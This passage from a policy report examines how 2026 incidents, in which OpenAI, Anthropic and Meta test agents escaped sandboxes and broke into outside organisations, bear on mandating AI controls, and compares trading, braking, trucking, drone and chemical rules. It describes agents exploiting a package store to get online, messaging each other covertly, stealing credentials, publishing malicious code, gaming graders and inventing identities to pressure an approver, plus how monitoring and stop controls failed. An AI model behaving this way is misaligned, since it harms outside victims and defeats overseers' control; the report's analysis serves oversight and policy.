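A costly precaution by a developer that faced no lawsuits, bad publicity or prospect of a law would separate the two explanations, but the 2026 record contains no example. OpenAI's conduct allows a rough comparison of the periods before and after the pressure increased. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing of models, and the tests lacked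 appropriate security checks. OpenAI had signed the White House commitments about three years earlier. It withheld a model only after the break-in, the lawsuit and the calls for legislation. The change suggests that the consequences of a public failure influenced OpenAI more than its promise had, but it does not settle the matter, because OpenAI is only one company and the later model may simply have been worse.

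## The July 2026 agent break-ins as case evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Developers rarely publish much about their controls, but the accounts of these failures show in some detail which controls were running, who noticed a problem and what they did about it.

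### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software from an OpenAI-hosted package store, which could reach the internet.

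According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited unknown flaws in the package store to get online, then used leaked credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face and look for solutions to the test. They also used the store to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Most of them already had a correct answer, obtained by an easier form of cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they wrongly believed the test also checked their method, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

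The sequence below combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and its later timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **26 May** | Agents in training reached the internet through the package store. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access and the messages. |
| **27 June** | A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop. |
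| **5 July** | After an outage, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of the package store. It took the store offline and then rebuilt it. |
| **7 July** | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. |
| **8 July** | Agents reached the internet again. |
| **11 July** | Agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers and ran commands on them. |
| **13 July** | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access. |
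| **16 July** | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent and said that it had told law enforcement. |
| **19 July** | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to investigate its agents. |
| **20 July** | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face. |
| **21 July** | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly. |

Some accounts give different dates, mostly because they start from different events. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, starts on 9 July, when the agents began using a system elsewhere as a base for the attack. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

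Accounts also differ on the date of OpenAI's discovery. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that staff saw signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI's report dates the alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to the following day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the companies' first contact on 16 July, while OpenAI's later report puts it on 17 July. In that contact, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its own data.

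In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days earlier. Hugging Face could have been faster too. Its security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

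The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in total. The earliest case dated from April.

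The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left a connection open, and neither of them knew. The three models involved behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
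- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It had considered that the internet might be real but talked itself out of the idea.
- **An internal test model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later gave more weight to the models' conduct. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of them "motivated reasoning". In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

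Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had similarly broken into another organisation's systems after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that in the same week the UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which an agent tried to get past an approval gate by inventing online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

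### Which controls were missing

| Control | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolation** | Present, but the agents got round it through the package store | Missing, because of a connection nobody knew about |
| **Live monitoring** | Network alerts were on, but software that reads a model's written reasoning was not | No real-time monitoring of the test logs |
| **Reassessment during the run** | Staff reviewed an alert on 27 June and let the run continue | Log reviews missed the problem until July |
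| **Stop** | Available, but OpenAI did not halt the tests over the break-in until 19 July | Used on 23 July, after the break-ins |
| **Notice to the victim** | 20 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack | 27 July, months after the earliest break-in |

Meta has disclosed too little to fill in a third column. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask whether staff had monitored the tests live and when Meta had told the victim.

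OpenAI's most serious lapse was probably the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The monitoring tool had worked, and people had investigated before making that decision. Another team had already seen agents reach the internet in late May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages between agents meant. A law that only required monitoring would not have changed this, because the company also needed a rule about which warnings should stop a run.

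OpenAI also did not use controls it already had. It monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate was made in hindsight, and staff would still have had to act on the alert.

The omission of monitoring supports claim (b), that companies under-use controls when nothing compels them. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, since they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure, but monitoring would not have spoiled the measurement in the same way.

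The agents' own judgement was no substitute for an enforced control. Some refused to take part because they recognised the activity as hacking. Another hesitated before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then continued when a different agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. Software that required a person's approval would not have accepted that message.

OpenAI did pause a model in a different case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI could therefore reassess and pause a model without a legal order, but it did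 not do so consistently.

### What each law would have required

California's SB 53 would have required live monitoring of the ExploitGym tests only if OpenAI had promised it in its published safety framework. Such promises can be hard to interpret. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the company disputed the accusation and called the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous.

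California's SB 53 probably did not require a report either. In the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien judge that the break-in likely fell below the reporting thresholds in that law and in Illinois's and New York's. Under SB 53, developers must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI found that agents had tried to fool the automated graders, but it saw little sign that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Covino and colleagues note that even when these laws do require a report, a short summary is usually enough.

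The EU's AI Act would probably not have required the missing controls. Its logging and oversight duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, and cybersecurity testing is not a listed high-risk use. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already had to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exclusion applies more clearly to the prototype that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never intended to release, than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI released that month. Even if the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident, because the Act defines serious incidents mainly by outcomes such as death, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure.

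Computer-crime law forbids break-ins but doesn't require a company to build a sandbox. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control. A court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. The Act requires intentional access, so carelessness alone is not enough, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

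Ordinary data-breach rules mostly bind the organisation that holds personal data. They could have required Hugging Face to protect its users' data and tell users about a theft, but they generally don't require an intruder to inform its victim. This matters most in Anthropic's cases, because the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins and so could not have reported them. They learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to search its records and contact them.

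The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day, according to Klonick (2026) in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. Had the bill been in force, it would probably have led OpenAI to report the incident. But OpenAI could already have stopped the run on 27 June, so requiring the ability to shut systems down would have helped only if the law also specified when to use it.

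### Errors that the owner does not know about

A legal duty to check that a sandbox is sealed would have been more useful in Anthropic's incidents than a duty to use a sealed sandbox, which would not have been enough because Anthropic and Irregular both thought they had one. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every route to the internet could have revealed the problem before the tests began. The simplest check is to try to open an outside website from inside the sandbox. Lawmakers could require that check without predicting which mistake a company would make.

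OpenAI's sandbox might have passed such a check, since the agents got out through flaws that even the package store's developer did not know about. But by early July the company had ample evidence that the store was a weak point. It fixed the problems it had found and restarted the tests within two days. A duty to have a second, independent barrier, or to show before restarting that the sandbox held, might have prevented the break-in. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from that research environment and accepted slower research in return, which suggests a safer design had been possible.

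Legislators can require detection more easily than perfect prevention, because they don't need to know how an agent might escape to demand a log, live monitoring and a named person who can stop the run. The 27 June decision shows that they should also require a default, such as stopping the run whenever an agent tries to leave its sandbox, unless staff establish that the alarm is false.

The case for a mandate is strongest for disclosure. OpenAI's announcement was formally voluntary, but Hugging Face had already published its account, told law enforcement and found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so investigators would probably have identified OpenAI anyway. The announcement then led Anthropic to find its own incidents and inform victims who had suspected nothing. A company that reports a failure gets little of that benefit itself, so companies are likely to report less than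 would be best for everyone.

A badly designed reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test runs, and a developer that expected a fine for every discovery might choose not to search. Legislators could reduce this problem by shielding developers from penalties for incidents they report promptly and by requiring regular log reviews.

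Compulsory safeguards can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked many of its requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. The company stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures. Still, a law that required such filters would need to let security teams bypass them quickly.

### What the companies changed afterwards

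OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

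Fortune (2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but in OpenAI's own account, staff do the pausing and fully automatic shutdown is a goal. The difference matters because staff let the run continue in June. According to its technical report, OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test if alerted staff do not respond quickly.

Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. According to OODA Loop, it also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that training had not resumed when Anthropic described the changes at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work and could not return until their teams had met set security criteria.

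Anthropic's new blocking tool is closer to technical enforcement than OpenAI's 30-minute rule. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the tool looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The tool can miss an escape, but it doesn't depend on an employee making the right decision at night.

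No law required these changes, some of which were expensive. They show that developers can strengthen controls quickly without a mandate. But developers made them only after break-ins, under the threat of lawsuits and legislation, and remain free to reverse them. Much of the technology was available earlier, so the delay was partly because developers had other priorities.

### How far the evidence reaches

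Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor measure of the risk from agents in ordinary use. The runs were mostly tests in which Anthropic had told Claude to break into something, and Claude ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An insurer's claims agent is therefore unlikely to behave like these agents, though it may fail in other ways.

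The set of known cases also depends on which developers looked for incidents. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incident, or may never have searched. The Anthropic and Meta cases are not fully independent, because both involved the same testing firm.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour but, according to Fortune (2026), asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the internet access in May and the decision of 27 June, which reveal the most about OpenAI's management. No law required any of the three developers to have the missing controls, so there is no comparison to show whether such a law would have worked.

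### Calls for binding rules, and a warning

Blunt Rochester wrote that Congress could not wait for a worse incident before setting federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Branch (2026), head of AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, went further in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calling the break-in a foreseeable result of leaving safety decisions to companies that profit from moving fast. Branch wants hearings, compulsory testing before release, independent checks of safety claims and a government power to intervene. The testing would itself need careful rules, since all three developers' models broke out during tests.

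According to the International Bar Association, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the company would welcome safety requirements for frontier developers. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single, independent statutory body to oversee AI. Its reasons included the misuse of biometric data and deepfakes, so its report is not mainly a response to the break-ins.

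Klonick, a law professor writing for the legal publication *Lawfare*, thinks the real problem was an ordinary company that cut corners, and that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover internal tests. She warns against concluding simply that "we need regulation". In her view, OpenAI's account of models too powerful to contain also serves as advertising and steers legislators towards kill switches. She recommends compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal tests.

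Klonick published this in July, before the companies had released most of the details. Her claim that someone "left the door open" fits Anthropic and Meta better than OpenAI, whose agents exploited previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI's later report supports her emphasis on management, because staff had seen agents get online weeks before the attack. Her proposals are more compatible with the Kill Switch Act than her criticism suggests, since the bill would require incident reports as well as a switch.

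## Voluntary and compulsory controls in other industries

This section looks at older industries because the July break-ins cannot show what a legal duty would have changed. Stockbrokers, carmakers, trucking companies and drone makers have used controls that act on a machine or its operator at the moment of action, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because the law required it. Researchers have measured some of the results, which bear on claim (c), that a legal duty changes conduct and reduces harm, and claim (d), that nothing short of a mandate works as well.

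### Checks on stock orders

A pre-trade limit is an approval gate run by software. Before a broker's system sends an order to a stock exchange, it checks the order against set limits on price, size and total exposure, and rejects any order that exceeds them. This closely resembles the insurer's $5,000 rule.

Before 2010, US exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory bodies had issued guidance and some rules on checking orders before they reach an exchange, and many brokers had such checks. Others let trading firms send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the market access rule, cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of US trading volume. Some brokers relied on their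 customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

Competition helps explain why, since a check delays an order slightly and some trading firms depend on being faster than everyone else. Wedbush Securities, a broker, told the SEC that applying filters to every order would remove the speed advantage of unfiltered orders and so encourage firms to use filters. In the race models, too, a competitor can take a precaution without falling behind once every rival has to take it.

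The rule took full effect on 30 November 2011. It requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders before they reach the market if they exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls. A broker may use tools supplied by an exchange, but it remains responsible for the result. It must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

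The SEC insisted on software because some trading programs could send 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and people took two minutes to notice, it could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (2021) examines 120 US stocks over the four months around the November deadline. Traders reacted more slowly to new prices after that date, which suggests that brokers did install the checks. Some strategies that depended on extreme speed disappeared. The dealers who post prices then had more time to update them before a faster trader could exploit an old one. They therefore lost less money to such trades, and competition led them to charge other traders less.

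The effect on each trade was small. In the 15 seconds after a trade, the price moved against the dealer by about 70 cents less per $10,000 traded (0.007%) than before the rule. The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* reports no such change around the same date a year later. Trading conditions for shares of small and medium-sized US companies also improved relative to similar Canadian shares, which the rule did not cover.

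This is good evidence for the first half of claim (c), because a legal duty changed what brokers did. It is also evidence against the objection that compulsory checks make a service worse for everybody, since only the fastest traders seem to have been worse off. But the study measured the cost of trading, whereas the SEC wrote the rule mainly to prevent runaway orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

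On 1 August 2012, with the rule fully in force, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on unintended trades it made in 45 minutes. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

In the days before, a technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. A change in 2005 had also left the old code unable to detect when it had bought or sold enough shares. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it sent out millions of orders, resulting in 4 million trades.

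Knight had several chances to stop this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any software that could block orders. By the end, the company held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Its main monitoring tool relied on a person to notice a problem and did not display the limits. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. With the market open, staff tried to repair the fault by removing the new software from the seven unaffected servers, which spread the problem to them.

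One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, so the company had the technology to do better. Knight had also reviewed its compliance with the rule and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, that review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. It did not cover what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

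The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule for more than a year. In its first case under the rule, it fined the company $12 million (SEC), less than 3% of what the accident had cost.

The Knight case is a problem for both supporters and sceptics of mandates. Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, yet it had no working gate because its managers had misjudged the risk. This counts against the sceptics' claim that a company with its own money at stake has reason enough to install one. But the legal duty did not make Knight install a gate either, and the regulator acted only after the loss. The rule may have prevented other accidents, though one disaster cannot show how many.

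Compliance is still incomplete. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, reports on its *Market Access Rule* page that its examiners have found firms without reasonable pre-trade limits. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, criticise the SEC for leaving brokers to piece together their duties from guidance and penalties. Fines in the rule's first decade totalled about $80 million by their estimate, and Knight alone lost almost six times that amount in one morning.

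### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver does not react in time. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. In December 2023 the institute reported that all twenty had kept the promise.

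The systems also reduced rear-end crashes. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the institute, compared police-reported crashes of cars that had automatic braking with those of the same models without it. Cars with the system ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. Her comparison measures the effect of the technology, not how many crashes the pledge prevented. Carmakers were already selling these systems and would have fitted some of them without the pledge. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

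The carmakers' pledge is the best case against claim (d), but it differs from the White House pledges on AI in ways that probably mattered. The carmakers promised a particular device by a particular date. The institute could buy any car, drive it at a target and publish the result. Drivers benefit from brakes that work, so carmakers could advertise them. Because nearly the whole industry had signed, no company had to fear that its rivals would save money by leaving the system out. Consumer groups had also petitioned NHTSA for a mandate early in 2016, which gave the carmakers a possible law to avoid.

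The pledge was modest, though. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in a 25 mph test, and the pledge did not cover pedestrians. Cicchino later found that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27% overall, but made no measurable difference in the dark on roads without street lights.

NHTSA's 2024 standard, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, addresses those gaps. It requires all new light vehicles to have collision warnings and automatic braking for both vehicles and pedestrians. A car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and must detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year.

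Whether it will do so is uncertain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the standard, and the Trump administration froze it soon after taking office. According to J. J. Keller, a compliance company, the amended text took effect on a revised date of 20 March 2025. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. In April, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that carmakers were unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply.

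Regulators can also weaken a mandate. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes how NHTSA eased a new rule on seat belt warnings after carmakers asked for more flexibility. Carmakers have already put basic automatic braking in nearly every new car under a voluntary pledge, while the deadline for the stricter legal standard is still years away. But there is little sign that they would have voluntarily agreed to the standard's harder tests, which they are now contesting in court.

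### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal rules have limited the working hours of US truck drivers since the 1930s, because tired drivers cause crashes. Levinson, in *'Data Driven' Review*, notes that drivers, their employers and their customers have always evaded the limits when following them cost money. Paper logbooks made that easy. An electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records driving time automatically. In this report's terms, it is an action log, and it cannot stop the truck.

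Many large trucking companies installed electronic logging devices voluntarily, but many small ones did not. Congress ordered a mandate in 2012. *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers* (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020) gives the deadline as 18 December 2017, after which nearly all companies without a device risked a fine. Strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

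Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested that prediction using crash data and records from about four million roadside inspections. They compared the period before the mandate with the periods of light and strict enforcement. The largest companies, most of which already had the devices, served as a comparison group.

Truck drivers complied with the hours rules much more often once the federal mandate for monitoring devices was enforced. Crashes did not fall and may have increased, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reports that crashes rose by 11.6% among drivers who owned a single truck and by 9% among companies with two to twenty trucks. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, especially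 at smaller companies that had not used the devices before.

Scott and colleagues explain this as offence displacement, an idea from criminology in which stricter control of one offence leads people to commit another. Truck drivers often earn money by the mile, so when they could no longer drive extra hours, some apparently drove faster.

The finding on compliance is firmer than the one on crashes, because crashes are rarer and have many causes. Balthrop said only that the mandate "did not immediately achieve" its goal, so drivers and companies may have adapted since. Still, FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm any improvement in safety.

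The devices met the first two tests of an effective control, since they were present and recorded hours accurately enough to change behaviour. They apparently failed the third, which is to reduce harm. The insurer's approval rule could fail in a similar way. If every claim above $5,000 waited days for a senior reviewer and staff had targets for settling claims quickly, staff might write more estimates of $4,900. The log would show perfect compliance with the rule, but some claimants would receive too little. A regulator that counted only approvals would miss these underpayments, so it would have to track them as well.

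### No-fly zones in drones

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Each drone's software compared the drone's position with a map and kept it out of restricted areas, such as those around airports. No law required this restriction, but pilots could not simply ignore it because the software enforced it. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) reports that DJI calls the original feature a goodwill gesture from a time when there were few formal rules for drones.

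In 2015, after drones came close to aircraft near John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring such software in every drone sold in the United States. The bill stalled. Leswing (2015) suggested that this might not matter, because the industry seemed willing to deal with the problem voluntarily.

That held for almost ten years. On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced its US no-fly zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official government maps. Pilots now see a warning they can dismiss. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reports that the company had made the same change in several European countries, starting in January 2024.

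DJI argued that the rules had matured. Aviation authorities now publish official maps of restricted areas, and drones must broadcast their identity and position (Remote ID), which makes offenders easier to catch. The company also said the zones had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" (DJI), but that description doesn't fit software that could stop a drone from taking off. Politics may also have played a part, since DJI faced a possible ban in the United States, and heise online raises the possibility that the company no longer wanted to help secure American airspace.

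The effect on safety is still unknown. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) mentions a DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. The collision took place on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the zones, so the removal did not cause it. If anything, the collision shows that the old system had gaps.

The episode is more useful as evidence of how long a voluntary control lasts. Customers had little reason to want the geofence, because it protected other people and sometimes blocked legitimate flights. DJI could withdraw it at any time through an app update, even from drones it had already sold. The provider of an AI agent could remove an approval gate just as quickly.

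The DJI case also shows that a law can weaken a voluntary control. Regulators made pilots responsible for where they fly and required drones to identify themselves, and DJI gave those rules as a reason to stop preventing illegal flights, in effect replacing a voluntary gate with a compulsory log. The same could happen if legislators require only action logs for AI agents, because providers might decide that the deployer is now responsible and make their gates optional. A law could guard against this by requiring providers to keep existing safeguards unless they can show that the replacement works equally well.

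### A chemical industry code without penalties

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme governs management practices, not individual actions, but researchers have studied it for longer than almost any other voluntary scheme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, under an approach that a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". They assessed their own progress, with no requirement for anyone outside the industry to check it, and the association expelled no one for falling short in the programme's first decade.

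King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from federally required reports of toxic releases and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

The companies that joined already tended to pollute more than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suspect that membership helped careless companies hide, because outsiders could no longer tell them from careful ones that had signed the same code.

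They are cautious about the stronger claim that membership slowed improvement. The effect disappears when they compare each company only with its own earlier record, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their models explain little of the variation in pollution. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it.

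Later research found mixed results. Using data up to 2001 and a different method, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership increased plants' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but also reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. This is roughly what the externality argument predicts, because an accident harms the company that has it, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours. A voluntary code may therefore help companies do what is already in their interest.

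The industry responded to the early criticism by tightening the scheme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has since argued that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on independent checks.

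The carmakers kept their pledge even though it had no formal penalties either. The main difference is that anyone could check whether a new car had automatic brakes. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and point to American nuclear power, where operators inspect one another and a federal regulator can act on what they find. The White House accord is closer in this respect to the early chemical code than to the nuclear scheme, because its auditors answer to the company's board.

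### A device, a result or a duty to manage risk

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), distinguish rules by what they require of a company. A law can prescribe a device, demand a measurable result, or oblige the company to study its own risks and plan for them. The insurer's agent could face any of these:

| What the law requires | Example | A version for the claims agent | How a company can comply and still cause harm |
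|---|---|---|---|
| **A particular device** | Electronic logs in trucks | Every payment must pass through an approval gate of a specified type | The risk moves to conduct that the device does not cover |
| **A measured result** | The 2024 braking standard | The gate must stop 95 of 100 test payments that break the rules | The product passes the tests but fails in conditions they leave out |
| **Risk management** | The market access rule | The insurer must work out how the agent could cause losses, set reasonable limits and review them yearly | Staff list the controls they have and never look for missing ones |

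A rule that requires a specific device is the easiest kind to enforce. An inspector can look into a truck's cab and see whether it has a log, and a small company knows exactly what to buy. But the rule works only if lawmakers correctly judge which device reduces harm. When Congress required logs in trucks, it treated excessive hours as the problem and did not change the practice of paying drivers by the mile.

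A performance standard lets companies choose the technology. NHTSA, for example, allows carmakers to detect pedestrians with cameras or radar. But the regulator needs a test that reflects real conditions. Under the 2016 pledge, a system could pass without detecting pedestrians at all. With AI agents, a company could also train the model or tune the gate to pass a known test, so inspectors would have to change the test payments regularly and keep them secret.

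Coglianese and Lazer think management duties are most promising where companies differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure results. Both conditions apply to AI agents. The SEC chose this kind of wording because a broker for small investors needs different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. But such duties can fail, as Knight's paperwork shows. Responsible Care, which also set out practices without requiring results, shows the risk of having no outside checks.

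The market access rule worked better than a management duty alone might have, because it also set a few specific requirements. The check has to run before the order reaches the market, be under the broker's own control, and compare orders with a limit set in advance. These requirements made Knight's failure easy to identify. The SEC didn't have to argue about whether the company's general approach to risk was good enough, because the $2 million limit was plainly not connected to anything that could block an order.

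A rule for agents could copy that structure. It might require every payment or permanent deletion to pass a software check just before it takes effect. The deployer would control the check and set a limit that it can justify. The insurer could choose $5,000 and a hospital a very different limit. Either could buy the check from a vendor but would remain responsible for it, as a broker does when it uses an exchange's tools. A careless company might still set a limit too high to be useful. The "reasonably designed" standard would give a regulator grounds to object, though FINRA's findings suggest that regulators would have to warn some companies more than once.

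### How well the comparison fits AI agents

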